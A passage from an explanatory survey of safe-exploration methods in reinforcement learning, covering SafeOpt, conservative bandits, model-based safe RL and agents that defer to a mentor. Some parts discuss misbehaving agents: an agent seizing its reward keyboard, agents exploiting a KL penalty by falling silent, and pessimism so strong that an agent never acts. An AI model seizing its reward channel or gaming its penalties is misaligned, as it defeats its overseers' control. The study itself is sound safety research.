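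Sui and colleagues proved that, if the assumptions hold, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe decision with probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses the failure probability δ. With the same probability, it comes within any chosen accuracy ε of the best reachable score after a finite number of trials. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), which extends SafeOpt to several safety limits at once, explains why the algorithm cannot stall. While the safe set stays the same, every trial reduces the uncertainty about decisions that might enlarge it. After enough trials, either the set grows or no growth is possible at that accuracy. Unlike the household robot with its switch, SafeOpt can learn about an untried decision from the scores of neighbouring decisions.

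The tests on real data replayed existing records. One used 351 stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, covering 126 electrode configurations. SafeOpt explored a large part of the configurations it could safely reach, whereas a standard algorithm without the safety rule soon chose one below the threshold. In a test on film ratings, SafeOpt recommended films below the threshold, but very rarely. Real ratings may not fit a Gaussian process, so the guarantee applies to them only approximately.

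### Keeping a way back

The therapist can turn the dial back after any trial, but a robot that drives into a crater may be unable to drive out, even if every spot on the crater floor is harmless. For such a robot, a state is safe only if it is harmless and the robot can return from it.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safety entirely in terms of the agent's ability to return. They call a policy δ-safe if an agent recalled by its operator at a random moment would get home with probability at least δ. A helicopter learning to fly, for example, would have to be able to land whenever the operator ends the lesson.

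The agent must also know how to get back. Suppose it can enter a room with two exits, only one of which leads home, and it doesn't know which. A way home exists, but any single plan for returning has only a 50% chance of working. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require one return policy that works across the agent's possible world-models. They proved that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means no known method does it efficiently in all cases. Their algorithm checks a stricter condition that is easier to compute, so it may reject some safe policies.

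The researchers tested their method on a simulated rover crossing 2 km by 1 km of real Martian terrain for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily enter places it could not leave. They measured learning by how much the rover reduced the entropy, or total uncertainty, of its height map.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in entropy |
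|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater, so a safety constraint can increase exploration where traps are common. But among the three constrained rovers, the least cautious, which was allowed a 30% chance of being stranded, learned the most. When the chance of avoiding being stranded had to be 100%, the rover could not explore at all, so someone still has to decide how much risk the knowledge is worth.

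*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) combined the return requirement with SafeOpt's growing set. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, adds a state to the set only if it can infer that the state is safe, reach it in one step from the current set, and return to that set through safe states. It then travels to the most uncertain state that might enlarge the set.

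The simulated rover explored an area of 120 by 70 metres at a resolution of one metre. It could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and the researchers set the safety limit at 25. A crater in one corner would have trapped it. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach and stayed out of the crater. A version without the return requirement soon reached a state with no safe path onward. A version that chose states without considering whether they might enlarge the safe set never acted unsafely but explored only a small part of the area.

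The rover's confidence intervals extended about 1.4 standard deviations on either side of each estimate, which is narrower than the safety proof requires. If Turchetta and colleagues had used the proof's formula with a 5% allowed chance of failure, the intervals would have been hundreds of times wider by the last iteration, and the rover could hardly have moved. They chose the narrower intervals to show that less conservative settings can be safe in practice. Their experiment supports the method, but it doesn't show that an agent can explore efficiently with the full safety guarantee.

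### Saving up for experiments

Where bad results only reduce reward, a designer can limit the total loss instead of ruling out individual actions. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its website but cannot let its revenue fall more than 10% below the usual level at any time.

Their solution gives the agent a budget for exploration. The agent has a default arm with an average reward of μ₀, and its total expected reward must always be at least (1 − α) times what the default would have earned by then. Each round on the default adds αμ₀ to the budget. The agent may try another arm whenever the budget would stay at or above zero even if that arm's average reward were only its lower confidence bound.

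In the ten-round example, the known option gives 0.5 and the untried one gives 0.9 or 0.1. With α at 0.1, the agent must average at least 0.45, so each round on the known option adds 0.05 to its surplus. A bad try would fall 0.35 short of the required average (0.45 − 0.1), and the agent needs seven rounds to build a surplus that large. It therefore tries the unknown option in the eighth round. If that option is good, the agent earns 6.2 over the ten rounds, compared with 5 for never trying it and 9 for trying it at once. Over a hundred rounds it would earn 87.2 out of a possible 90, so the delay matters little when the agent has a long time to use what it learns.

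Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, follows the optimistic UCB rule when the loss budget allows it and otherwise plays the default. They proved that its regret is at most that of ordinary UCB plus a term proportional to 1/(αμ₀), apart from constants and logarithms, so halving the permitted loss doubles the extra term. They also proved that no algorithm can avoid an extra term of about this size in the worst case. A simpler plan, which plays the default first to build up a budget and then explores without checking it, multiplies the whole regret by 1/(αμ₀).

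When the agent can explore depends heavily on how the constraint is worded. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires the agent to earn at least 1 − α of the default reward in every round. Under that rule, the agent in the example could never try the unknown option, however much reward it had saved, because a reward of 0.1 is below 0.45. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026) instead lets the designer grant a starting reserve. With a reserve of 0.35, the agent could try the option in the first round.

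*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that an experiment can trap an agent in a state where even the default policy performs badly. The agent then keeps losing reward after it stops experimenting, and no fixed amount of saved reward can offset a loss that continues forever.

### Learning how the world responds

SafeOpt works best when there are only a few numbers to adjust, because it has to keep track of which decisions are safe. Newer algorithms learn a model of how the agent's actions change its surroundings and use it to work out which policies are safe. They assign a penalty to harmful events, such as collisions, and require a policy's expected total penalty per episode to stay below a limit d.

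*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that keeps a set of plausible models and runs only policies whose expected cost is below the limit in the worst of them. Among these policies, the agent first chooses the one that should lead it through the situations its models predict with the least certainty. After a set number of episodes, it switches to maximising reward. The algorithm is thus pessimistic about cost and optimistic about exploration. The paper proves that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs is within the cost limit, and that the agent eventually finds a policy close to the best it can safely reach. However, doubling the length of an episode multiplies the number of episodes the proof requires by at least 64.

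In tests on a simulated pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, ActSafe incurred no safety cost during ten episodes of exploration, while a version that used only the average model did. ActSafe also ended with a lower reward than the less careful algorithms, which As and colleagues attribute to its pessimism.

Exploring first and earning reward later can mean a long period of poor performance. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with an algorithm called SOOPER, which relies on a cautious policy the designer already has. Before each action, SOOPER makes a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if it takes the action and then hands control to the cautious policy. If this estimate plus the cost so far reaches the limit, it hands over control immediately instead. For example, with a limit of 10 and a cost so far of 4, it would take an action with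 an estimated further cost of 5 but not one with an estimate of 7.

SOOPER trains its exploring policy in a simulation built from its learned model. A simulated episode ends whenever the cautious policy would have to step in, and the exploring policy then gets only the reward expected from the cautious policy from that point on. This rewards the exploring policy for finding behaviour that is safe and better than the cautious policy's. Wendl and colleagues proved a safety guarantee for every episode and a bound on the total regret during learning, which ActSafe lacks. SOOPER also beat other safe-exploration methods on two sets of simulated tasks.

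These methods require finding the worst of infinitely many plausible models, which is usually intractable. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) present SBSRL, an algorithm that instead draws a finite number of models at random and requires a policy to meet the cost limit, with some margin, in all of them. With enough samples, one of the models is very probably close to the truth. SBSRL then maximises reward over the safe policies that would also yield a minimum amount of information. If the most rewarding safe policy is informative enough, the agent gives up no reward to explore. When no safe policy would yield that much information, exploration ends.

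Vignola and colleagues tested a neural-network version of SBSRL on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive round a stack of tyres to a goal. The controller acted 60 times a second, and its observations included the last five measurements of the car's state to allow for delays. The cost was the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions. The researchers trained the controller on recorded drives, then let it learn on the real car, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. SBSRL earned more reward than its starting policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout. A version that required only the average of its cost estimates to meet the limit, rather than every estimate, had higher costs during training. Three runs with one car and one obstacle are limited evidence, but they show that an agent can keep improving on real hardware under this kind of constraint.

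These guarantees are weaker than they sound, because a limit on expected cost doesn't rule out rare disasters. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.1, a policy that crashes in one episode out of ten meets the limit. Vignola and colleagues name stricter limits on individual states as future work. They also note that their method needs someone to reset the system after each episode, which a trap would prevent. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring the agent to stay within the limits at every step, indefinitely, while it is still learning.

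The guarantee may also weaken the longer an agent learns. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that every policy its algorithm tries is safe with probability at least 1 − Tδ, where T is the number of iterations. For a 95% guarantee over 1,000 iterations, δ must be 0.00005.

### What the designer has to know first

All these methods need a safe place to start, and As and colleagues call safety without any prior knowledge of the system unrealistic. A designer can often get a starting policy from a simulator or from records of earlier behaviour. But in ActSafe's tests with camera images, the agent took its first 200,000 steps without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. That was less than 5% of its total experience, and As and colleagues compare it to practice under supervision. An agent knows least during this period, so the method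 leaves the danger of early learning for someone else to manage.

The designer must also know how quickly safety can change. On the therapist's dial, it changes by at most 1 point per setting. If the therapist underestimated this limit and used an L of 0.5, SafeOpt would certify settings 0 to 6 after the first trials of setting 3, although setting 0 causes pain. If the therapist overestimated it and used an L of 2, SafeOpt could not certify even the neighbouring settings. It would stay at setting 3 forever, back in the loop in which caution prevents learning.

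*Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* counts this number as an additional critical setting that most methods require. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) avoids it by treating a decision as safe when the lower end of its confidence interval is above the threshold. This replaces one assumption with another, because the width of the interval depends on how smooth the score is assumed to be in the Gaussian process. Turchetta and colleagues had to tune their model of the terrain to get both safety and useful exploration. They could do this in a simulation, but an agent in a new place would have to get the smoothness right without making a mistake first.

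Finally, there must be some warning before harm occurs. A rover can detect that the ground is getting steeper while the slope is still safe, and a patient can report mild discomfort before pain. The switch in the hallway gives no warning. The robot cannot press it slightly and see whether the freezer gets slightly warmer, and it would learn little about this switch by pressing others. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that safe exploration is impossible if safety can change abruptly from one state to the next. In that case the safe set never grows to include the switch, and the robot is no better off than the pessimistic agent.

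ActSafe and SOOPER depend less on what the agent can sense, because a learned model can predict a collision before it happens. But they need a cost function that identifies harm, so they wouldn't protect the freezer if the designer forgot to include it. An impact penalty might protect things the designer left out.

### Better ground beyond a gap

Even if every assumption holds, the agent may miss the best option. Setting 16 on the therapist's dial scores 7, one point more than setting 5. To reach setting 16 step by step, SafeOpt would have to pass setting 10, which causes pain. Even with perfect measurements, the safe set would stop growing at setting 9. More trials or a longer planning horizon wouldn't help.

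Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt with the best decision it can reach from its starting set, rather than the best decision overall. Papers on the newer methods do the same. Vignola and colleagues prove their result only for policies connected to the initial safe ones by a continuous path of safe policies, and they note that the full set of safe policies may consist of separate pieces.

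Defenders of the view can reply that they knowingly accept this loss. On a second dial, the scores could be the same up to setting 9 but keep falling after that, so that every higher setting is painful. An agent that has tried only safe settings gets the same data from both dials. If it would jump to setting 16 on the first, it would also jump on the second and hurt the patient. Any agent that is sure to be safe on both dials must therefore give up the extra point on the first.

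The reply is convincing when the loss is small and the possible harm is severe. It is less convincing if nearly everything worth finding lies beyond the gap, as it might for an agent that starts with a single safe action. Some gaps result from the agent's caution. Vignola and colleagues point out that a smaller safety margin can join regions that a larger one separates. An agent that measures more precisely or draws more sample models can use a smaller margin, so part of the loss shrinks as its knowledge improves.

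Outside information can let SafeOpt reach the settings on the other side of setting 10, which no amount of precision can do. If another clinic had already used setting 14 safely, the therapist could add it to the starting set. SafeOpt would find that setting 14 scores at least 4.5, certify settings 12 to 16, and soon discover that setting 16 is the best on the dial.

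## The view that a pessimistic agent should leave exploration to a mentor

The therapist could reach the best setting on the dial only because another clinic had already used a setting beyond the painful one. Cohen and Hutter design an agent that gets this kind of outside help from a mentor. The agent plans for the worst case and runs no experiments of its own, but it sometimes lets the mentor choose its next action. The mentor may do something the agent would have refused to try, and the agent learns from the result.

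The case for this design is that an agent can learn from a new action without choosing it. If a mentor who already behaves safely in the same surroundings tries the new actions, the designer can keep the agent pessimistic to guard against dangers that nobody thought to list.

The design also requires fairly little of the mentor. In some other designs, a supervisor watches the agent and intervenes when it is about to do something dangerous. Cohen and Hutter point out that a supervisor may not recognise a complicated sequence of actions as dangerous, even though the same person would never carry it out. Their mentor only has to behave normally, although the design still fails if the mentor's normal behaviour is unsafe.

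The agent has to generalise from what it has seen the mentor do, because a flat is hardly ever in exactly the same state twice, and an action that was safe last week may not be safe after an electrician has rewired the hallway. Its pessimism limits how far it generalises. Cohen and Hutter accept that a simpler rule, under which the agent repeats only what it has seen the mentor do in the same state, may be enough for a weak agent in a simple environment.

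### How the agent chooses and when it defers

The agent takes its world-models in order from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets. It then finds the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. Cohen and Hutter call an agent with β at 0.95 "95% pessimistic".

Suppose the household robot has four models of the hallway switch, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

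| What the switch does | Probability | Value of pressing | Value of leaving it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns on a lamp | 60% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Nothing | 25% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cuts power to the freezer | 11% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Sets off the fire alarm | 4% | 0.1 | 0.5 |

A 95% pessimistic robot considers the first three models, whose probabilities add up to 96%. Pressing the switch is worth 0.2 in the worst of them, so the robot doesn't press it. A 50% pessimistic robot considers only the lamp model, so it presses the switch.

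Before acting, the agent decides whether to defer to the mentor. It holds a second set of beliefs, about which policy the mentor follows, and updates them whenever it sees the mentor act. The decision takes three steps:

1. The agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, each according to its probability, and calculates what the mentor would earn if both were correct.
2. It adds a random positive amount to the worst-case value of its own best policy.
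3. It defers if the mentor's figure is still higher. It also defers whenever its own worst-case value is zero.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the resident would press the switch. It has a 30% chance of drawing both the lamp and a resident who presses. In that case, the mentor's figure is 0.9 and the robot's own is 0.5, so the robot defers if the random amount is below the difference of 0.4. If the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, this happens 20% of the time. No other draw gives the mentor more than 0.5, so the robot has a 6% chance of deferring at each step.

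If the resident then presses the switch and a lamp comes on, the robot can rule out the other models and use the switch itself, so it has less reason to defer again. If the resident leaves the switch alone, the robot lowers its estimate of the chance that the resident would ever press it, which also makes it less likely to defer again.

The rule favours the mentor because it compares a randomly drawn estimate of the mentor's value with a worst-case estimate of the agent's own. If a pessimistic agent also used a worst-case estimate for the mentor, it would have no more reason to hand the mentor the switch than to press it itself.

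Cohen and Hutter assumed that the agent's world-models include the true environment and that its models of the mentor include the mentor's true policy. They proved that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually either matches or exceeds that of the mentor's policy or falls short by an arbitrarily small amount, and the probability that the agent queries the mentor falls to zero.

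The proof is by contradiction. If the mentor's policy kept being clearly better, the agent would keep deferring and would repeatedly observe that policy in use. Its credible world-models would then come to give similar estimates of what the policy earns. The policy's worst-case value would therefore be close to its true value, and the agent would choose a policy at least as good.

### Respecting precedent

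The main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Cohen and Hutter proved that, for any such event within a broad class, the agent never causes it for the first time with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w).

Here w is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true world-model, and c is the initial probability of a certain rival model divided by w, so c × w is the rival's initial probability. A program within the agent's limits on time and memory has to be able to recognise the event, but the designer doesn't have to describe it or even think of it.

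The rival model matches the true environment until the event happens, and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. No observation before the event can therefore change the two models' relative probabilities. If the rival is among the models the agent considers, any policy that causes the event next has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then prefers any policy with a higher worst-case value, and if there is none, it defers to the mentor.

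The rest of the proof shows that the rival probably stays in the set. Suppose w is 0.001 and c is 0.1, so the rival starts with a probability of 0.0001. If β is 0.99999, the models the agent leaves out have a total probability of less than 0.00001. The rival can therefore drop out only if its probability falls to a tenth of its starting value, which requires the true model's probability to fall by the same factor. By a standard inequality, the chance of this ever happening is at most 10%, so the agent respects the precedent with probability at least 90%.

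The guarantee depends heavily on how much the agent already knows. The table compares this agent with one that starts with a probability of 50% on the true model, again with c at 0.1:

| β | Guarantee if w is 0.001 | Guarantee if w is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | none | 98% |
| 0.9999 | none | 99.8% |
| 0.99999 | 90% | 99.98% |
| 0.999999 | 99% | 99.998% |

Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose every action for an initial period. The agent then starts from the beliefs it has at the end of that period, which can give the true model a much higher probability.

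The rival model works like Leike and Hutter's hell environment, but their agent had to consider hell very likely, whereas a pessimistic agent with β at 0.99999 avoids an action because of a rival with a probability of only one in 100,000. Cohen and Hutter use this avoidance as a safeguard, although it caused learning to fail in Leike and Hutter's agent.

The safeguard applies to good events as well as bad ones. Pressing the switch is also unprecedented at first, so a sufficiently pessimistic robot will probably never do it, even if the switch would turn on a lamp. Once the resident presses the switch and rewards continue, the robot can discard the rival model. The mentor is therefore essential to the design, because the agent has no other reliable way to learn that an unprecedented event is harmless.

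The protection is weaker for events that are harder to describe. Under a prior that favours short programs, a rival model needs extra code to recognise the event, and the more code it needs, the smaller c is. If c were one in a million and w were 0.5, a 99% guarantee would require β to be at least 0.999999995. A designer can't tell how high to set β without knowing which disaster to expect.

If the designer sets β too close to 1, the agent will consider, for every possible action, a model in which that action ends all reward. Every policy will then have a worst-case value of 0, so the agent will always defer to the mentor. In the post that introduced Cohen and Hutter's design, Cohen wrote that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started acting and would almost certainly be less likely to earn more reward than a human.

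### Doing better than the mentor

Even a very pessimistic agent can do more than copy its mentor. Cohen and Hutter showed this with an example in which an agent can choose heads, for a reward of 1, or tails, for a reward of 0.5. The mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin and so earns 0.75 on average. They proved that the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever the value of β. Because the mentor has chosen heads many times, the action is not unprecedented, and the agent can improve on the mentor by choosing it more often.

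The same example shows a weakness in the precedent theorem. An observer testing whether the coin is fair would probably never become 99% certain that it is biased if the mentor made every choice, but is sure to become that certain eventually with the agent in charge. If the theorem covers this event, a very pessimistic agent will probably not complete it itself. The last heads must then usually come on a step when the agent has deferred and the mentor's coin lands heads.

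The theorem therefore limits only who takes the last step towards an unprecedented event. Through a long series of familiar actions, an agent could still bring about a situation that the mentor would never have created, and the mentor's normal behaviour might then cause the harm. A mentor who can be trusted to avoid a disaster when acting alone may not avoid it in situations that the agent has created.

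Cohen and Hutter give an informal reason for expecting the agent to outperform people on real tasks. Roughly, a 99% pessimistic agent will act on any pattern it is more than 99% confident is real. They suggest, hesitantly, that people "very often" fail to notice and exploit patterns that their own observations make 99% likely. If so, the agent would outperform its mentor by making better use of the data they share.

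Cohen and Hutter also see a case where refusing to experiment is useful. An agent rewarded through a keyboard may have two models of its reward. In one, the reward is whatever number someone types, and in the other, it is how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent could benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that takes both models seriously would expect little reward from doing so, because under the second model it would displease the operators. They present this only as a plausible motivation for pessimism.

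### Mentee

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes Mentee, an agent that leaves all deliberate exploration to a mentor but maximises ordinary expected reward, without pessimism. The paper shows that exploring enough to become optimal in every computable environment can be ruinous, and it offers Mentee as an alternative to agents that must explore this much.

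Mentee decides whether to defer by estimating how much it would learn. For a period of m steps under the mentor's control, it calculates how far it expects its beliefs to move, counting both its beliefs about the environment and its beliefs about the mentor. It then defers with probability

Σₘ Σₖ 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min{1, (η/m) × G(m, k)}.

G(m, k) is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from following the mentor for m steps, and k runs from 0 to m − 1. The designer sets η, which controls how readily Mentee defers. The terms with k above 0 raise the probability of deferring during a period that has already begun, so that the mentor has a real chance of finishing it. The weights add up to 1, and one-step periods get half the total. With η at 0.1, a single step expected to yield 5 bits of information adds 0.5 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.25, or 25 percentage points, to the probability of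 deferring.

Cohen and colleagues proved that this probability falls to zero and that the value of Mentee's policy at least approaches that of the mentor's. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn. When watching the mentor would teach it almost nothing more, it can accurately predict what the mentor's policy would earn, and it will not keep following a worse one.

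Unlike an agent that weighs the value of information, Mentee may defer to the mentor to learn facts that couldn't change its decision. The pessimistic agent is more selective and normally defers only if it finds a credible case in which the mentor earns more.

The researchers tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid containing walls, traps and reward dispensers. Each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step after the agent entered it. The dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 three quarters of the time. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Mentee initially gave equal weight to 15¹⁰⁰ possible mentor policies. It could handle this many because it treated each square separately.

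Over 20 runs, Mentee earned a higher average reward than its mentor and three agents that explored for themselves. Those agents kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. It lost some reward because the mentor sometimes led it away from a dispenser and it was slow to return.

This experiment shows that an agent can learn from a mentor who is safe but has no skill at the task. It is weaker evidence for Mentee's rule for deferring, because the three agents it was compared with had no mentor and the researchers didn't test other such rules. Mentee is safe only while it explores. If it generalises badly from what it has seen, it can enter a trap while pursuing reward, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. A pessimistic agent is designed to avoid that mistake, but the experiment didn't include one.

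### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that nobody can build the pessimistic agent in full. It has to update the probabilities of a vast set of world-models and find the policy with the best worst-case outcome across them. Cohen and Hutter say this is feasible only when the set of models is very simple. They reply that their design can inspire approximations, which may keep its properties in practice, and that any progress in approximate Bayesian reasoning will help.

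The proofs also assume that the true environment is one of the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter answer that the designer can include every world-model that a program could compute in a broad sense, which makes the assumption almost harmless. But including so many models makes the first problem much worse, and a set small enough to compute with is unlikely to contain an exact model of a real home. If the true model is missing from the set, the precedent theorem no longer applies, because the rival model it relies on is a copy of the true one.

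Another objection is that the results about reward and queries hold only in the limit, so a designer can't use them to tell whether the agent will match its mentor after a thousand steps or a trillion. Cohen and Hutter would have preferred finite bounds, but knew of none for agents in environments this general, apart from bounds on how well an agent predicts the results of its own policy. They add that traps rule out any general bound on regret.

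Plaut and colleagues object to using the reward guarantee as the standard. It compares the agent with the mentor from whatever situation the agent has reached, so it can rate an agent in a trap as a success, as can Hutter's count of wrong decisions. The precedent theorem partly addresses this problem, because falling into a new kind of trap is an unprecedented event. Plaut and colleagues instead prove that total regret and the number of queries both grow more slowly than time in environments where similar situations call for similar actions.

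The objection closest to the original problem is that the agent learns mainly what its mentor shows it. If the resident never touches the switch, the robot will probably never find out what the switch does, and the guarantee of matching the mentor doesn't require it to. A pessimistic agent that learns from a fixed dataset has the same limitation. Leaving exploration to a mentor therefore suits tasks in which the mentor already takes most of the useful actions but chooses badly among them, and it helps much less when nobody has tried the best action.

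### Imitation with a finite bound

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, obtain a finite bound by giving up on outperforming the mentor. Their agent only tries to act as the mentor would, with no reward to maximise and no need for a model of the world. It applies pessimism to its predictions of the mentor's actions.

The agent keeps a set of the most probable models of the mentor. A model belongs to the set if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number chosen by the designer. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the agent queries the mentor with the remaining probability.

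Suppose one model assigns a 70% probability to the resident pressing the switch and the other assigns 20%. The robot presses it 20% of the time, leaves it alone 30% of the time, and asks the resident the remaining 50%. If the models assign the same probability, the robot doesn't ask.

If w is now the initial probability of the mentor's true policy, that policy stays in the set forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. Cohen and colleagues also proved that if one cubes the query probability at each step and adds up the results over the agent's whole life, the expected total is at most

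(number of actions) × (24/w + 12)/α³.

If the agent has two actions, and w = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the true policy stays in the set with a probability of at least 90%, and the bound is about 504 million. This bound is very loose, because the agent could ask for help 10% of the time for 504 billion steps without exceeding it. Reducing α to 0.001 raises the probability to at least 99% but makes the bound a thousand times larger.

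The agent did far better than this in a small simulation. It learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency by imitating an employee who knew their tastes. Each choice had four features, such as whether the restaurant had a Michelin star, and there were about half a million possible models of the employee. A client would quit once the choices clearly didn't match their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the agent asked for help about 487 times per run and no client ever quit. Clients wanted a restaurant on about three eighths of the steps, so the agent asked for help with about 4% of their requests.

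Cohen and colleagues also proved that if an event is extremely unlikely with the mentor in charge, it remains unlikely with the imitator in charge. However, making a disaster a thousand times less likely under the mentor lowers the bound on its probability under the imitator by much less than a factor of a thousand. The proof again requires the mentor's true policy to be among the agent's models, a condition they call infeasible in many real settings. They also have no general method for choosing α, because a good choice depends on w, which the designer has to estimate.

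### Staying close to a trusted policy

A related idea is common in the training of language models. Developers reward a model for good answers but subtract a penalty when it departs from a base model that imitates human text. The penalty is the KL divergence, which is large when the trained model often produces outputs to which the base model assigns very low probability. Like a mentor, the penalty discourages behaviour that people wouldn't show.

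Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the penalty can fail because the base model only predicts what people would do. In an unprecedented situation, a careful predictor must give some probability to people starting to behave in a simple but strange way. If that probability is one in a million, an agent that adopts the behaviour incurs a single penalty of about 14 nats, the unit in which they measure the divergence. After the switch, the predictor gives high probability to more of the same, so continuing adds almost no penalty.

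A theorem covers agents that are penalised for departing from an ideal Bayesian predictor of human behaviour. It shows that after any simple event that has never happened before, some policy earns nearly the highest possible reward with only a small penalty, even if the people the predictor learned from would never act that way. More training data hardly helps, because there is nearly always some simple event that hasn't happened yet.

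To test whether something similar happens in practice, the researchers trained agents to play a teacher in conversations with a simulated student. The reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded, and the language model Mixtral served as both the base model and the student. Each agent had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. A budget of 10 nats is enough to make behaviour that had a one in 22,000 chance certain.

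The agents with the larger budget learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Agents with the smaller budget also moved towards silence, but less completely. When another language model compared the conversations, it rated the untrained base model above the larger-budget agents 89% of the time and above the smaller-budget agents 85% of the time. Longer conversations with the same budget didn't make silence rarer, since the agent used most of its budget at the start.

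The researchers trained seven agents and discarded one that earned much less reward than the others. The results from the remaining six support the claim that agents can exploit, with little penalty, simple behaviour that a predictor fails to rule out. The experiment doesn't test whether the most rewarding policies are simple. The silence was also unhelpful rather than dangerous.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base model with the pessimistic imitator. Suppose one credible model of a human teacher gives constant silence a probability of one in 22,000 and another gives it zero. An ordinary predictor that weights both models equally gives it a probability of one in 44,000, so a budget of about 10.7 nats lets an agent become silent. The pessimistic imitator uses the lower probability, zero, so no finite budget lets the agent become silent. If the true teacher is among the credible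 models, an agent that stays within its budget relative to the imitator also stays within it relative to the teacher.

The agent again must ask for help when the credible models differ too much for it to act. Cohen and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator for a large language model. They suggest a group of separately trained models might be a start, but hesitate to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might leave out a credible prediction of what the teacher would do. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour may limit how far an agent can surpass people.

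*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies pessimism to checking another system's actions. For each proposed action, the method looks for a theory of the world that is plausible and predicts a high chance of harm. It multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of harm the theory predicts, then picks the theory with the highest result. The checker can then reject the action if that theory's predicted chance of harm is too high.

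Suppose one theory has a probability of 90% and predicts a 1% chance of harm, while another has a probability of 10% and predicts a 50% chance. The average chance of harm is 5.9%, so a check that allowed up to 10% would let the action through. The cautious method multiplies each theory's probability by its predicted chance of harm, which gives 0.009 and 0.05. It picks the second theory because its product is larger, and rejects the action because 50% is over the limit. Bengio and colleagues proved that, for independent observations from a fixed source, the chosen theory's predicted chance of harm eventually stays at or above the true chance. They too assume that the true theory is among those considered, and their result doesn't give the number of observations needed.

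Their method avoids dangerous exploration, but it has no mentor to supply the missing experience. If the agent rejects every proposal to press the hallway switch, and its data include no case of anyone else pressing it, the theory in which the switch ruins the food stays as plausible as before.

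## The view that an agent should ask only when it cannot tell what is safe

A safety check that rejects every untested action protects the agent but keeps it from learning. On this view, the agent should ask a mentor when an action fails the check. When it can tell that an action is safe, it acts alone and pursues reward without applying a penalty or worst-case estimate.

The main argument for this view is that asking lets an agent be cautious without giving up much. The pessimistic agent in the ten-round example gives up possible reward in every round by staying with the option it knows. An agent that asks needs to ask only once, and the answer also helps it in similar situations later. If it eventually stops meeting unfamiliar situations, it no longer needs to ask, and it then gives up almost nothing by being cautious.

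Asking can also settle questions that the agent cannot answer from its own data. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered counter and later finds a vase there. The robot cannot tell from its training data whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. A person could answer in a moment, but no person could check every action of every robot. If the robots decide when to ask, one person can supervise many of them.

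### Would the mentor ever do this?

Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher, described two dangers for a learning agent in the post *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The agent can fall into traps, or it can suffer from "Bayesian paranoia", in which it considers so many untried actions to be possible traps that it never tries them. Leike and Hutter's agent with a dogmatic prior is an extreme case of this paranoia. Kosoy's solution was to let the agent hand individual decisions to a mentor.

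The first version required a mentor who knew both the environment and the reward, and whose choices became more reliable as the agent planned further ahead. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) requires much less. The mentor must never enter a trap, and in every state must have a probability above some small ε of taking an action that is best in the long run. Kosoy calls such a mentor "ε-sane". A mentor who chooses at random qualifies if every action is safe.

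The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which combines a world-model with a policy that the mentor might be following. It then repeats four steps:

1. It draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and plans the best policy for it. It keeps to this hypothesis for a fixed number of steps before drawing again.
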